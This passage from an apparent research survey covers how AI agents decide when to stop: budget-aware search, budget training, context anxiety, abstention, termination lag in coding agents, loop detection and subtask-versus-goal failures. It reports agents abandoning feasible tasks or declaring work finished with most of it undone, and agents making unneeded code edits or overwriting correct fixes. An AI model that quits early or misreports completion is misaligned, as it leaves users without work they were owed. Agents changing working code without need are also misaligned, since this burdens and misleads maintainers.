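5. The search continues after the first answer until the budget runs out, and the harness returns the answer with the highest value. If there is no answer yet, it forces one from the most promising branch.

The probability of choosing branch $i$ is

$$P(i) = \frac{v_i^{1/\rho}}{\sum_j v_j^{1/\rho}},$$

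where $v_i$ is the branch's value and $\rho$ is the remaining share of the tool calls or tokens, whichever is smaller. With two branches valued at 0.8 and 0.4, the harness chooses the better one 67% of the time at the start and 94% of the time when a quarter of the budget is left. It therefore explores early and concentrates on the best lead later.

With the open model GPT-OSS-20B and at most five tool calls, the method answered an average of 33.8% of questions exactly right across four question sets. The comparison method, which makes separate attempts and takes a majority vote, scored 19.4% with five calls and 33.4% with 20. This is a large reduction in calls, but the comparison method uses much of its budget repeating the same work.

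Branching alone didn't help. With ten calls, a tree that chose branches at random scored 21.5%, below the 26.8% for voting. Adding the critic's values raised the score to 30.9%, and then adding the budget formula raised it to 38.8%.

Li and colleagues also prove that, with a large enough budget, the method will reach an answer with high probability. The proof assumes that some line of enquiry makes measurable progress at every step, and it does not show that the answer will be correct.

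*Inference-Time Budget Control for LLM Search Agents* (Fang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a controller with two stages. During the search, it scores the options of searching, splitting the question into parts, and answering. To score each action, it combines estimated progress with signs such as repetition, subtracts a penalty that depends on the remaining budget, and divides the result by the amount of budget the action would use. This is a rough version of the marginal rule, with a fixed formula in place of the unknown probabilities.

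After the search, the controller may replace the answer with a refined version built from the same evidence. It does this only to fix narrow errors, such as a "yes" that should be "no", because rewriting can spoil a correct answer.

Fang and colleagues tested this with very small budgets, from one tool call and 100 output tokens to three calls and 500 tokens, and counted any run that exceeded either limit as a failure. With Qwen3-32B, the controller beat the Budget-Aware Value Tree in 15 of 16 combinations of question set and budget. It beat BATS, an earlier method that shows the model its remaining budget, in only 10 of 16. Results with the larger Qwen3.5-122B were mixed.

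Removing the budget penalty hurt performance more than removing any other part of the first stage. But a larger budget didn't always help. On one question set, the full method's score for word overlap with the correct answer fell from 0.60 to 0.56 when the budget grew from two calls and 300 tokens to three calls and 500 tokens.

### Training agents to keep to a budget

Training can teach an agent to ration its budget. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, October 2026) reports experiments with two Qwen3.5 models on AppWorld and a simple grid game. The harness showed the agent its total and remaining budget every turn. Before this training, the larger model completed 37% of AppWorld tasks within a 36-step budget, and the smaller one 19%.

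The researchers compared reward schemes that treat overspending differently, and the table shows four of them. The last column shows how many percentage points, on average, each scheme's rate of success within the budget fell below the best scheme's rate at the same budget.

| Reward scheme | Treatment of overspending in training | Gap to the best |
|---|---|---|
| Trunc | The harness ends the run at the limit | 7.6 |
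| Gate | The run continues but earns nothing | 3.3 |
| Gate-Neg | The run continues and earns −1 | 6.0 |
| Dual | The run loses up to 0.5 depending on how often agents overspend at that budget, and up to 0.5 for how far it overspends | 2.9 |

Gate probably beats Trunc because runs that continue past the limit give the agent examples of what not to do. Gate-Neg generally produced the best compliance with the limit, but it also made agents complete fewer tasks, probably because its penalty works like one for false claims of success. Under Gate, an agent near its limit loses nothing by continuing, while under Gate-Neg continuing is worthwhile only if the agent is more likely to finish within the limit than to exceed it.

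The trained agents adapted how they worked as well as when they stopped. Agents trained under three of the better schemes made about 1.9 tool calls per step when they had 10 steps and 1.5 to 1.6 when they had 32. Agents trained only to complete tasks made about one call per step regardless of the budget.

This behaviour carried over to budget sizes not in the training data and to a different benchmark of personal-assistant tasks. But Lamb and colleagues trained a separate agent for each environment and type of resource, so their results are not evidence that an agent trained on step limits can handle a token limit. They also used one random seed per setting, so the small difference between Gate and Dual may be due to chance.

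### Context anxiety

A model may also finish early because it believes it is approaching a limit, whether or not it is. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 began wrapping up its work prematurely as it neared what it believed was the end of its context window, the maximum amount of text a model can take as input. This behaviour is known as context anxiety.

Summarising earlier parts of the conversation freed space but didn't fix the problem, because the same agent continued with a shortened history. The harness had to clear the context completely and start a new agent with notes from the old one. These resets worked, but they used extra tokens, took time and made the harness more complicated.

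The resets were no longer necessary with Opus 4.5. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* calls them "dead weight" because the behaviour was gone, while the engineer who built the museum website wrote that Opus 4.5 had "largely removed" it. Developers should therefore retest such workarounds when they change models.

One explanation for context anxiety is that models overestimate how many tokens they will need. *Lost in Context* (2026) reports that models that showed the behaviour overestimated by about 24%, while models that attempted the problems without showing it underestimated by 19%. A model that expects to run out of tokens may declare a problem unsolvable without trying. The difference doesn't prove that bad estimates cause early stopping, since a model inclined to give up may produce a high estimate to match.

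*Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (2026) uses the same term for a different behavior, in which models shorten their conversation history long before they need to. Claude Opus, when not instructed to wait until the context was 85% full, first did this at a median of 16% of a 128,000-token budget. Shortening the history doesn't end the run, but it may remove a requirement the agent needs to judge whether the task is finished.

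### Tasks that the agent should not finish

Some tasks can't be done with the tools available, and the best outcome is then for the agent to stop early and report that it failed. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) created such tasks by removing necessary tools. They point out that recognising one early can save a lot of computation, because agents may otherwise go through long chains of reasoning and repeated tool calls.

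A test with only impossible tasks would reward an agent that always gave up. *AgentAbstain* (2026) avoids this by using 263 pairs of tasks, where the agent should act on one version and abstain on the other. The 17 models handled both versions correctly in 33.0% to 59.5% of pairs. On average, their accuracy was 21 percentage points higher when they should act than when they should abstain. Poor general ability doesn't fully explain these errors, because the median agent still failed to abstain 41% of the time on pairs where it could complete the task. Agents were also no more careful when an action would change data than when they only had to provide information.

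How readily an agent should give up depends partly on how much more finishing would cost. If success is worth $20 and finishing would cost another $3, continuing is worthwhile as long as the chance of success is above 15%. An agent that stops as soon as failure seems more likely than success would therefore abandon many tasks worth attempting. But if the task is forbidden or continuing could damage data, the agent may have to stop even when success is likely.

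Lu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Runaway is Ashamed, But Helpful*, measured how many successes agents lose by stopping early. They either added an instruction to the prompt that allowed the agent to exit, or asked the same model after every step whether the run should end. In a combined version, the agent could exit only after both methods favoured it. They tested four open models in simulated households, laboratories and games. These results illustrate the range:

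| Model and environment | Exit method | Success rate | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, household | Separate question | 76.1% → 70.2% | 19.0 → 13.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, household | Both | 76.1% → 80.6% | 19.0 → 17.0 |
| Mistral 24B, household | Prompt instruction | 58.2% → 31.3% | 25.9 → 17.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, grid game | Separate question | 41.1% → 16.1% | 27.1 → 6.6 |

Lu and colleagues describe the losses as minor. That is fair for some combinations, but in the last two rows agents gave up on many tasks they could have completed. Requiring both methods to agree usually preserved more successes but saved fewer steps. Even then, it lowered the 70-billion-parameter model's success rate on the grid game from 49.1% to 40.2%. The models date from 2024, so current ones may be better at judging when to give up. Most of the steps that could be saved here are in runs that fail, whereas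 stopping a coding agent once its tests pass saves steps after it has apparently succeeded.

A harness can limit the harm from giving up wrongly by trying something else after the agent exits. When Lu and colleagues had a stronger agent take over after an early exit, the pair performed better with the same total number of steps. A verdict such as "impossible" in Claude Code's /goal could trigger a similar handover, or a question to the user about a missing tool. If the harness ends the run instead, it should record the run as failed and keep the reason, so that whoever picks up the task doesn't use up another budget discovering the same obstacle.

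## Working on after the task is done

An agent can also spend its budget on a task it has already finished. What it does after its work first meets the success condition falls into four groups:

- Useful verification looks for faults that the agent can't yet rule out, for example by running the project's tests for the first time after an edit.
- Surplus work costs money but leaves the result as it was, for example by running the same tests again on unchanged code.
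- Harmful edits break something that worked.
- Loops repeat the same actions and get the same results.

Researchers can sort the steps this way afterwards because they have the hidden tests, while the agent has only its own. *Done, But Still Working* (Yang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in the runs it examined, about 30% of the patches that had just passed the agent's tests failed the hidden ones. An agent is therefore right to keep checking while the chance that another check will lead to a repair is high enough to justify the extra work. A check that finds nothing wrong with a correct patch looks wasted in hindsight, but the agent would have needed the same check if the patch had been wrong.

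### Measuring termination lag

In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) recorded coding agents' patches after every step on SWE-bench tasks. A program between the agent and the model saved the difference between the current and original code before passing on each request. After each run, they tested every distinct patch with the benchmark's hidden tests. The agent never saw the results, so the measurement couldn't affect its behaviour.

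The success condition here is that the patch passes the hidden tests. If it first does so at step $F$ and the agent stops at step $S$, the termination lag is $S - F$ steps. The normalised lag is its share of the whole run:

$$\text{normalised lag} = \frac{S-F}{S}.$$

An agent that writes a correct patch at step 10 and stops at step 50 has a lag of 40 steps and a normalised lag of 80%. The medians in the table cover runs that ended with a correct patch, while the last two columns give shares of all runs that produced a correct patch at any point. SWE-bench Multilingual has 300 tasks in nine programming languages.

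| Model and benchmark | Median lag | Median normalised lag | Broke the patch, then repaired it | Broke the patch and ended unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, Verified | 16 steps | 35% | 3% | 1% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, Multilingual | 18 steps | 37% | 10% | 8% |
| Laguna-XS.2, Verified | 57 steps | 60% | 11% | 5% |
| Laguna-XS.2, Multilingual | 56 steps | 54% | 31% | 8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, Verified | 10 steps | 54% | – | – |
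| GPT-6 Luna, Verified | 6 steps | 36% | 8% | 4% |

After the first correct patch, agents spent 48 to 63% of their steps on verification, such as running tests or writing new ones. They spent another 15 to 29% reading files, searching the code and reviewing changes. Only 2 to 6% of the steps edited the source again, except for Seed-OSS-36B on the harder SWE-bench Pro, where 19% did. In hindsight, most of the steps after the first correct patch were therefore unnecessary, but few were harmful.

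Working on after a correct patch still lowers some models' scores. Laguna solved 48% of the Multilingual tasks, and would have solved about 52% if every run had stopped at its first correct patch.

The lag is an upper limit on the wasted effort. Cim and colleagues point out that once a patch passes the hidden tests, further work can't improve its score. That work may still improve the patch, for example by adding the documentation that maintainers expect.

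Some agents write a correct fix and then overwrite it. In *Coherence Collapse*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed 914 failed runs in which the harness SWE-agent had edited the right functions. In 97 of them, the agent had made an edit that closely resembled the reference fix, then overwrote or damaged it. In five runs across the whole study, the agent had written exactly the reference patch, and all five patches passed the hidden tests when the researchers resubmitted them. Saving every version would preserve such patches, but the researchers identified them by comparing them with the reference fix, which a harness doesn't have in ordinary use.

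Kim and colleagues attribute 39.7% of the 914 failures to "coherence collapse", in which an agent reaches correct code and then loses it. The label seems too broad, because most of these agents had done no more than edit the right file three or more times, with none of the edits surviving.

### Replaying runs under different stopping rules

Stopping earlier saves money but also prevents some repairs. To measure both effects, Yang and colleagues replayed the agent's commands from recorded runs in order, without calling the model. They saved the patch after each command, scored the patches with the hidden tests and added up the cost to that point. A stopping rule doesn't change anything before the stop, so the researchers could work out exactly what the agent would have submitted and what the run would have cost.

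Replay also removes most of the random variation between runs. Detecting a 2-point change in the share of solved tasks takes 56 tasks with replay and about 1,200 with new runs, more than SWE-bench Verified contains. The method depends on accurate replay. The final patch matched the original in 4,009 of 4,012 runs, although this doesn't confirm that every intermediate state matched.

The main comparison was between two rules:

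- First pass: submit as soon as the agent runs any of the project's tests on a non-empty patch and they pass.
- Twice passed: submit once the agent's test runs have passed twice without any change to the patch in between.

The main model, Qwen3.6-27B, ran in two harnesses, mini-SWE-agent and SWE-agent. In mini-SWE-agent, it ran 18 more commands after its patch first passed, which accounted for 42% of the runs' cost. In 80 to 87% of these runs, it then submitted the patch it already had.

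Yang and colleagues also calculated how much a stopping rule could save, without solving fewer tasks, if it had the hidden test results. A rule that could stop a run only when the agent's own tests passed could save 25% of the cost in mini-SWE-agent and 57% in SWE-agent. A rule that could stop after any command could save 75% in mini-SWE-agent, with 39 points coming from ending successful runs as soon as the patch is correct and 36 from immediately abandoning runs that never succeed. Agents don't have this information, but the figures suggest that recognising hopeless runs could save about as much as recognising finished ones.

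In a replication on 386 new runs in mini-SWE-agent, the twice-passed rule saved 22.8% of the cost and lowered the share of solved tasks by 1.0 point. Yang and colleagues had decided beforehand to accept that the rule preserved quality only if the 95% confidence interval ruled out a loss of more than 2 points. The interval did not rule out such a loss, so the experiment does not show that the rule is harmless. Their first analysis found no loss and passed this test, but its scoring left out some of the agents' changes. The first-pass rule saved 24 to 31% of the cost across the sets of runs and lowered the share of solved tasks by up to 3.9 points.

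On these estimates, the 1-point loss from the twice-passed rule is acceptable only if a solved task is worth less than about 23 times the cost of a run. If a run costs $1 and a fix is worth $100, the rule saves $0.23 per run but loses an average of $1 in missed fixes. When fixes are valuable, much of the work that looks wasted may therefore be worth paying for.

### Why the same rule costs more in one harness

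The change in the share of solved tasks is the product of three factors:

$$\Delta Q = -\,r \cdot u \cdot \delta.$$

Here $r$ is the share of runs in which the rule fires, and $u$ is the share of those runs in which the agent would later have changed its patch. The net repair per change, $\delta$, is the share of changed patches that went from failing to passing minus the share that went from passing to failing.

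In SWE-agent, the twice-passed rule fired in 88% of runs, the patch later changed in 40% of those, and the net repair was 0.08. The loss is $0.88 \times 0.40 \times 0.08 \approx 0.028$, or 2.8 points. In mini-SWE-agent, the net repair was similar (0.07), but the patch later changed in only 10% of the stopped runs, and the loss over all recorded runs was 0.3 points. The loss is larger in SWE-agent mainly because its agents are more likely to change the patch after their tests have passed twice.

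Some of that extra work is useful. Between the first pass and the end of the run, agents in SWE-agent turned 24 failing patches into passing ones and broke 3 passing ones. That is a net gain of 21 in 386 runs, so the first-pass rule lost 5.4 percentage points there.

Further work can also do more harm than good. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the net repair was −0.18, so the twice-passed rule raised the share of solved tasks by 0.9 points. For Qwen3-Coder, Gemma-4 and GLM-4.7-Flash, the rules fired in at most 6% of runs, because these models seldom ran the project's tests and got a passing result.

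A developer can measure $r$, $u$ and the savings from ordinary runs, but measuring $\delta$ requires hidden tests. If the patch almost never changes after the tests pass, stopping there is fairly safe whatever $\delta$ is. The study ran eight open models, without extended reasoning where possible, so the numbers may differ for the strongest commercial agents.

### Telling, asking and training agents to stop

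Changing the prompt didn't help much. When Yang and colleagues told the agent to submit once its fix worked and the relevant tests passed, costs fell by only 8.4%. They also asked the agent at its first pass whether to submit. It chose to submit in 6 to 7% of 439 cases, although 61 to 72% of the patches it kept working on were already correct. A fresh copy of the model, given only the issue, the patch and the test result, recommended more work on 160 of 272 correct patches. Counting passes worked better than these three methods.

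Prompts can easily increase checking, however. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (Weinberger and Hozez, 2026) found that asking for unusually strong certainty added a median of 1.75 tool calls after the agent had succeeded, without improving results. In the most extreme case, an agent reran a passing test suite six times. Runs with the most redundant checking cost 18 times as much as runs with none and were no more successful. Checking may account for only part of that difference, because one of the two harnesses both ran more tests and cost far more per solved task.

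Discouraging checks also has risks. On a task with an ambiguous specification, a prompt that encouraged early stopping led to hidden-test failures in three of five runs, compared with none of five under the ordinary prompt. The agents had not read the project file that contained the requirements.

Training worked better than prompting. Yang and colleagues took the model's own runs, cut them at the point where the tests had passed twice on the same patch, and trained the model to submit there. They also included earlier points from the runs, where they trained the model to continue as before. The labels came only from the agent's own test results. On 256 other tasks, six separately trained versions cut costs by an average of 30.0% and lowered the share of solved tasks by an average of 1.2 points, with individual versions ranging from a 3.1-point loss to a 1.2-point gain. As with the rule itself,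 the saving is well supported, but a loss of more than 2 points remains possible.

The position of the stopping examples mattered, since a version trained to stop at random points solved only about 2% of tasks. A version trained on the same runs without any stopping examples saved nothing. In SWE-agent, training, like the rule itself, cut costs (by 56.9%) but also lowered the share of solved tasks (by 3.2 points).

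### When the right action is to change nothing

Sometimes the success condition holds before the agent starts. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler et al., 2026) tests agents in this situation with FixedBench, a set of 200 SWE-bench Verified issues whose fixes are already in the code. Outdated reports like these are common in real projects. The agent should leave the code unchanged, though it may add tests or edit comments and documentation.

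The five models made unnecessary code changes in 35 to 65% of cases, even when they could run the code and the project's history included the fix. The wording of the request had a large effect:

| Instruction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 left the code alone | GPT-5.4 mini left the code alone |
|---|---|---|
| The issue text only | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to address the issue | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
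| Reproduce the bug, then fix it or report that it is gone | 80.5% | 88.5% |

Sonnet sometimes changed the code even after recognising that the bug was gone. It recognised this about equally often under the last two instructions (79.5% and 81.0%, as classified by a model), but left the code alone much more often when the instruction presented doing nothing as an acceptable result. Gloaguen and colleagues suggest that training on tasks that always require a change has taught models to act. More reasoning didn't significantly help GPT-5.4 mini.

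The last instruction has a serious drawback, because it also made agents more likely to leave faulty code alone. On 150 issues with an incorrect or incomplete fix, Sonnet wrongly made no changes in 81.3% of cases and GPT-5.4 mini in 93.6%, compared with 70.7% and 77.3% when they had only the issue text. Even those lower rates are higher than the rates at which the same models left correctly fixed code alone. The two tests used different issues, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that these agents responded more to signs that someone had already worked on the bug than to whether the bug was gone.

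FixedBench counts any change to the program's code as a failure, so it measures unnecessary edits rather than damage. Some of the edits had no effect on what the program did, but they still give maintainers more code to review, and each one risks breaking something.

### Repeated refinement

Agents also revise their work in rounds, and a vague goal such as "fix any remaining bugs" gives them no clear point at which to stop. Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, had two small models repeatedly look for bugs in short programs. The models had no tests and no record of earlier rounds. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made one change per round to programs that had started out correct, it broke a working program in 29.3% of rounds and repaired a broken one in 6.2%. If these rates stayed constant, the share of working programs would settle at

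$$\frac{0.062}{0.062+0.293} \approx 17\%.$$

Many runs ended in a cycle, with the model adding and removing the same changes indefinitely. Some cycles alternated between a working and a broken program, so whether the user got a working one depended on whether the round limit was odd or even.

*Is Three the Magic Number?* (Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues, 2026) studied loops in which a model repairs its code after a failed test or compiler error. The loop ends when the check passes. The first three or four repairs produced most of the improvement, and gains fell to nearly zero after five to seven. These loops level off instead of getting worse, probably mainly because they don't send passing code back for another repair. The study used inexpensive models, and stronger ones may need fewer rounds.

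Feedback also helps outside code. *RefineBench* (2025) scores answers against checklists. When models revised their answers without guidance, their average scores changed by −2.5 to +2.6 points, and the best reached only 31.3%. With feedback on what to fix, Claude Opus 4.1 reached 94.3% by the third revision. The main difficulty seems to have been identifying what was missing rather than correcting it.

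A harness could end such a loop when the drafts stop changing. *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026) reports that when GPT-5.5 revised scientific abstracts ten times, most of the changes came in the first few rounds, and only small changes in wording followed. However, a stable draft can still be wrong, because stability shows only that the model has nothing more to change.

A round that finds few faults is also weak evidence that a search for faults is complete. *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an audit that found 15, 8, 12, 2, 8, 1, 4, 1 and 0 defects in successive rounds of checking eight instruction files. Stopping after the fourth round, when the count had dropped to 2, would have missed 14 of the 51 defects. The count rose again in the fifth round partly because the audit's scope had widened.

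### Detecting loops

Exact repetition is easier to detect than unnecessary refinement. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) defines a looping action as a tool call that repeats any earlier call with the same arguments and gets the same result. Checking a delivery's status again doesn't count if the status has changed.

On CodeGym, a set of tasks that require many tool calls, the small model Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of runs when it had its full history and in 57.3% when the harness summarised older steps to save space. In a separate test, deleting the record of the last completed call from the history raised the share of cases in which the model immediately repeated that call from 3.3% to 48.8%.

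Runs with loops failed more often. With summarised histories, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 48% of its looping runs and 12% of the others. Loops waste steps, which may cause some failures, but hard tasks may cause both loops and failures, so these rates don't show how many failures the loops caused.

When a harness blocked repeated calls and returned the earlier result, Qwen3-8B still tried to repeat a call in 71.3% of tasks, about as often as without the block. Chen and colleagues therefore trained the model on its own runs, pairing a looping action with the first different, non-looping action that came later in the same run and training the model to prefer the later one. This reduced the share of runs with loops from 57.3% to 6.1% and the average number of steps from 15.0 to 4.7, while the success rate stayed about the same (25.1% before and 25.9% after). With the larger Qwen3-32B, success rose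 from 37.7% to 44.8%.

Some endless loops come from the harness's own code. Hou and colleagues confirmed 68 of these in 47 of the projects they searched, and none had an effective limit on the repeated path. In one project, the program ignored errors in reading the model's reply and kept asking for a plan until it got one it could read. If the model had kept returning badly formatted plans, the program would have kept running, and the user would have kept paying, indefinitely.

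A detector also has to allow for legitimate repetition. Chen and colleagues' definition makes a second run of a passing test suite a looping action if its output is identical, even though the twice-passed rule relies on that same evidence. OpenHands is more lenient and classifies an agent as stuck only when the same action has returned the same result four times in a row.

*CANDID* (2026) describes a two-stage detector for desktop agents. A fixed rule first checks the recent actions for a repeated pattern. The agent's own model then examines the task, the screenshot and the recent steps to confirm that the agent is looping. If the model confirms the loop, the harness blocks actions of the same type on nearly the same spot, so the agent can't get around the block by clicking a few pixels away.

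During this recovery, the harness also prevents the agent from declaring the task done. That is sensible if the agent is stuck. But an agent may also repeat an action because it hasn't noticed that the first attempt worked, like the one that kept adding sheets in Excel, and forcing it to try something else could do further damage. A safer harness would check the success condition before trying to break the loop.

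## Finished subtasks and unmet parent goals

Checking the success condition before stopping helps only if the agent checks the right condition. This is harder on long tasks, because agents usually divide the work into subtasks and mark them as done one at a time. An agent can mark every subtask as done and still not meet the parent goal, which is the goal the subtasks together should achieve.

### When a subtask ends

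Reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards, has a precise account of how a subtask ends. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, introduced the option, a skill that takes several steps and has three parts:

$$o = \langle I, \pi, \beta \rangle.$$

Here $I$ is the set of states in which the skill can start, $\pi$ is the policy that chooses actions while it runs, and $\beta(s)$ is the probability that it ends on reaching state $s$. Suppose a household robot has to fetch a glass of milk, and one of its skills opens the refrigerator. The skill can start when the robot is in front of the closed door, and $\beta$ is 1 once the door is open. $\beta$ does not depend on whether there is milk, so the skill ends even if the refrigerator is empty. An option can also end at a time limit, whether or not the skill worked.

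Language-model agents rarely have such explicit conditions. A subtask is often just a line in a plan, and the model's judgement replaces $\beta$.

### Four ways to miss the parent goal

Suppose subtask $i$ has the success condition $g_i$ and the agent marks it done at step $t_i$. The run ends at step $T$ with the parent goal $G$ unmet. If the agent had to arrange a conference trip for under $900, any of these could have happened:

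- The agent wrongly marked a subtask as done, so $g_i(s_{t_i})$ was false. The hotel's website timed out, and the agent recorded a booking that doesn't exist.
- A later subtask undid an earlier one, so $g_i(s_{t_i})$ was true but $g_i(s_T)$ is false. The agent booked the hotel, then cancelled it to bring the total under $900.
- The subtasks omit something. Every $g_i(s_T)$ is true, but the traveller also needs a visa and the plan has no step for it.
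- The parts do not fit together. Every $g_i(s_T)$ is true, but the flight arrives on May 12 and the hotel booking starts on May 13.

A more reliable agent will mark fewer unfinished subtasks as done and undo less of its own work. But even if it completes every subtask, it will still miss the visa and the first night's hotel, because those faults are in the plan. The conditions $g_1, \dots, g_n$ can all hold when $G$ does not, which is why Deng's proof about completion gates had to assume that the passed gates imply the goal.

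The boundary between an omission and a misfit is not sharp. Once somebody thinks of a possible misfit, the agent can add a subtask such as "make sure the dates match", which it can complete or fail like any other.

### The Sussman anomaly

The standard example of one subtask undoing another is the Sussman anomaly, which the computer scientist Gerald Sussman described in the 1970s. It comes from classical planning, in which programs search for a sequence of actions that leads to a stated goal. A robot hand can move one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of that block. Blocks A and B are on the table, and block C is on A. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C.

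Suppose the planner completes one subgoal and then the other, starting with "A on B":

1. The hand moves C to the table and puts A on B. The first subgoal now holds.
2. To achieve "B on C", the hand has to move B, but A is in the way. It puts A back on the table.
3. The hand puts B on C. The second subgoal now holds, but the first no longer does.

Starting with "B on C" doesn't help. The hand can put B on C immediately, but C is still on A, so the hand has to take B off again to free A.

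The two subgoals are compatible, and each is easy alone. The shortest solution interleaves them by moving C to the table, then B onto C, then A onto B. The first move prepares for "A on B", but the hand has to put B on C before it puts A on B.

An agent that relied on its checklist would stop after step 3 with A on the table. If it rechecked both subgoals, it would notice the problem and put A back on B, reaching the goal in five moves instead of three. Repairs are this easy only when actions are reversible. If a later subtask has deleted the only copy of a file, the agent can discover the loss by rechecking, but it can't restore the file.

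### Ten subtasks at 97%

Even a good plan can fail because a parent goal often needs every subtask. If a task has ten required subtasks, each truly done 97% of the time, and failures are independent, the chance that all ten are done is

$$0.97^{10} \approx 0.74.$$

About one run in four therefore ends with at least one subtask unfinished. For 95% of runs to finish every subtask, the agent would have to complete each subtask 99.5% of the time.

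Failures are often related, because one misread instruction can spoil several subtasks. The chance that all ten subtasks are done ranges from 70%, if failures never occur together, to 97%, if they always do.

The plan can also be wrong. If completing every subtask would meet the parent goal in only 90% of plans, and this is independent of how well the agent carries them out, the chance of meeting the goal falls from 74% to 66%.

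### Long business workflows

*SkillHorizon* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) measured how often finished parts add up to a finished task. Its 1,050 generated tasks are set in seven simulated businesses, where later activities use the results of earlier ones. The workload of each task is the number of tokens in the tool calls and results of a program that solves it. In the documentation business, the smallest tasks have 6 to 10 linked pages and the largest have 52 to 105.

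Five models attempted every task. At the end of each run, a program counted the local goals met, such as correctly published pages, and tested whether the whole task met its requirements. The figures below are averages over the five models.

| Workload (tokens) | Local goals met | Tasks delivered | Delivered, if at least 80% of local goals met | Delivered, if all local goals met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
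| Up to 64K | 90.4% | 75.5% | 92.1% | 99.7% |
| 64K–128K | 80.0% | 55.7% | 85.8% | 100% |
| 128K–256K | 71.0% | 43.7% | 80.2% | 100% |
| 256K–512K | 57.5% | 33.6% | 75.9% | 100% |
| 512K–1M | 46.8% | 22.3% | 65.7% | 96.3% |

Among runs that met at least 80% of their local goals, the share that delivered the task fell from 92.1% to 65.7% as the workload grew. Only 11 of the 2,435 runs that met every local goal failed the task (last column), and the other failures in the 80% group had unmet local goals. The main cause of failure was therefore not that finished parts didn't fit together.

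Part of the fall comes from the 80% threshold. The smallest research tasks have three local goals, so a run reaches 80% only by meeting all of them. The largest have five or six, so a run can miss one and still reach 80%.

Omissions and misfits are rare here partly because the researchers defined the local goals carefully. The goal for a page is met only if its published version is current and matches the entry in the project tracker. The program checks this at the end, so the goal is unmet if the page has become outdated. An agent that writes its own subtasks will probably define them less carefully, so more of these faults should remain after it has marked them all finished.

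Nine of the 11 exceptions were large maintenance tasks in which the agents repaired every device but failed at least one system-wide requirement, such as returning services to operation or accounting for resources.

In the social-media business, agents ran scripts that calculated campaign settings and then submitted the results. The scripts ran without errors, but the receiving system rejected an average of 3.4% of these submissions in the smallest tasks and 16.5% in the largest. Most rejections concerned which earlier posts the agent had used as sources or how heavily the campaign's audience was already being targeted. Without the receiving system's check, the agent could have marked the calculation as finished and moved on.

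Many agents also stopped with most of the work undone. In the largest tasks, 54.0% of failed final answers came from agents that had met less than a quarter of the local goals and still had more than half of their tool calls left, compared with 2.4% in the smallest tasks. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to finish after completing 11 of 81 pages and using 172 of its 1,715 tool calls. The harness prompted it for confirmation, and it confirmed. The instructions allowed agents to end an incomplete task if they explained what remained, so some of these runs may have ended with an accurate report that the work was incomplete.

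These results depend heavily on the harness. On 50 finance tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 9 times in the researchers' harness and 42 times in Codex, which used a different tool interface and managed the conversation history differently.

### Subgoals in games and on websites

In some tasks, the parent goal is to meet every subgoal. *LOLPlay* (Yu, 2026) tested three models on 36 tasks, with 82 subgoals in total, in the video game League of Legends, which keeps running while the model works out its next action. At its best setting, GPT-6 Astra met an average of 40.3% of the subgoals per task but completed only 25.0% of the tasks.

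The nine tasks that Astra completed account for most of that subgoal score. In the other 27, it met only about 20% of the subgoals on average, so most of its failures were not close to complete. Across all models and settings, 284 of 324 runs failed, and 108 of these had met some of their subgoals.

In one of those 108 runs, Astra's character had to kill a monster and then destroy an enemy tower. It killed the monster, but the model took 145 seconds to produce its next actions. During that time the character died, and by the next screenshot an inactivity warning covered part of the screen. The tower was still standing when the run ended.

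A subgoal count can also exaggerate progress, because some subgoals only require the agent to preserve something, such as the character's life. At low or medium reasoning effort, DeepSeek-v4.1-Flash used up its permitted replies in 55 runs. Of the 28 subgoals it met in those runs, 23 were of this kind.

*Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) tested agents on 104 tasks on live websites, giving them human-written plans with an average of three subgoals. One model call judged whether each subgoal had been met, and another judged the whole task. GPT-5 nano, a small model from 2025, completed every subgoal in 38.5% of plans and succeeded at 36.4% of tasks.

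The two rates are close enough that the judge's errors could explain the difference. In samples of 50, it disagreed with a human on 9 subgoal verdicts and 7 final verdicts. So with a good plan, most failures seem to have happened inside the subtasks. For example, one agent had to filter results by the safety department but clicked a button labelled "Safety", which led to a page about the company's safety practices.

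The model's plans in ordinary language left out 4.2% of the steps in the human plans and covered another 5.7% only partly. One human plan specified Audi cars made between 1992 and 2015, but the model's plan filtered for cars made before 2015, so an agent could carry out that step correctly and still include cars from 1990.

The model's plans may also have included unnecessary steps, since 29.4% of their steps matched nothing in the human plans. A harness that waits for every step to be completed could keep an agent working after it has met the parent goal.

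### What a coordinator learns from a subagent

In systems with several agents, a coordinator usually assigns the subtasks and decides when the whole task is finished. Cemri and colleagues (2025) developed MAST, a taxonomy of the ways such systems fail. Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, a review of 27 papers, describe its three categories as specification issues, misalignment between agents, and verification failures. Four of MAST's 14 failure modes directly concern the decision to stop:

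- agents don't know the conditions for ending the task
- they end it too early
- they check the result incompletely or not at all
- they check it incorrectly

These are kinds of failure, so four out of 14 is not an estimate of how often such failures occur.

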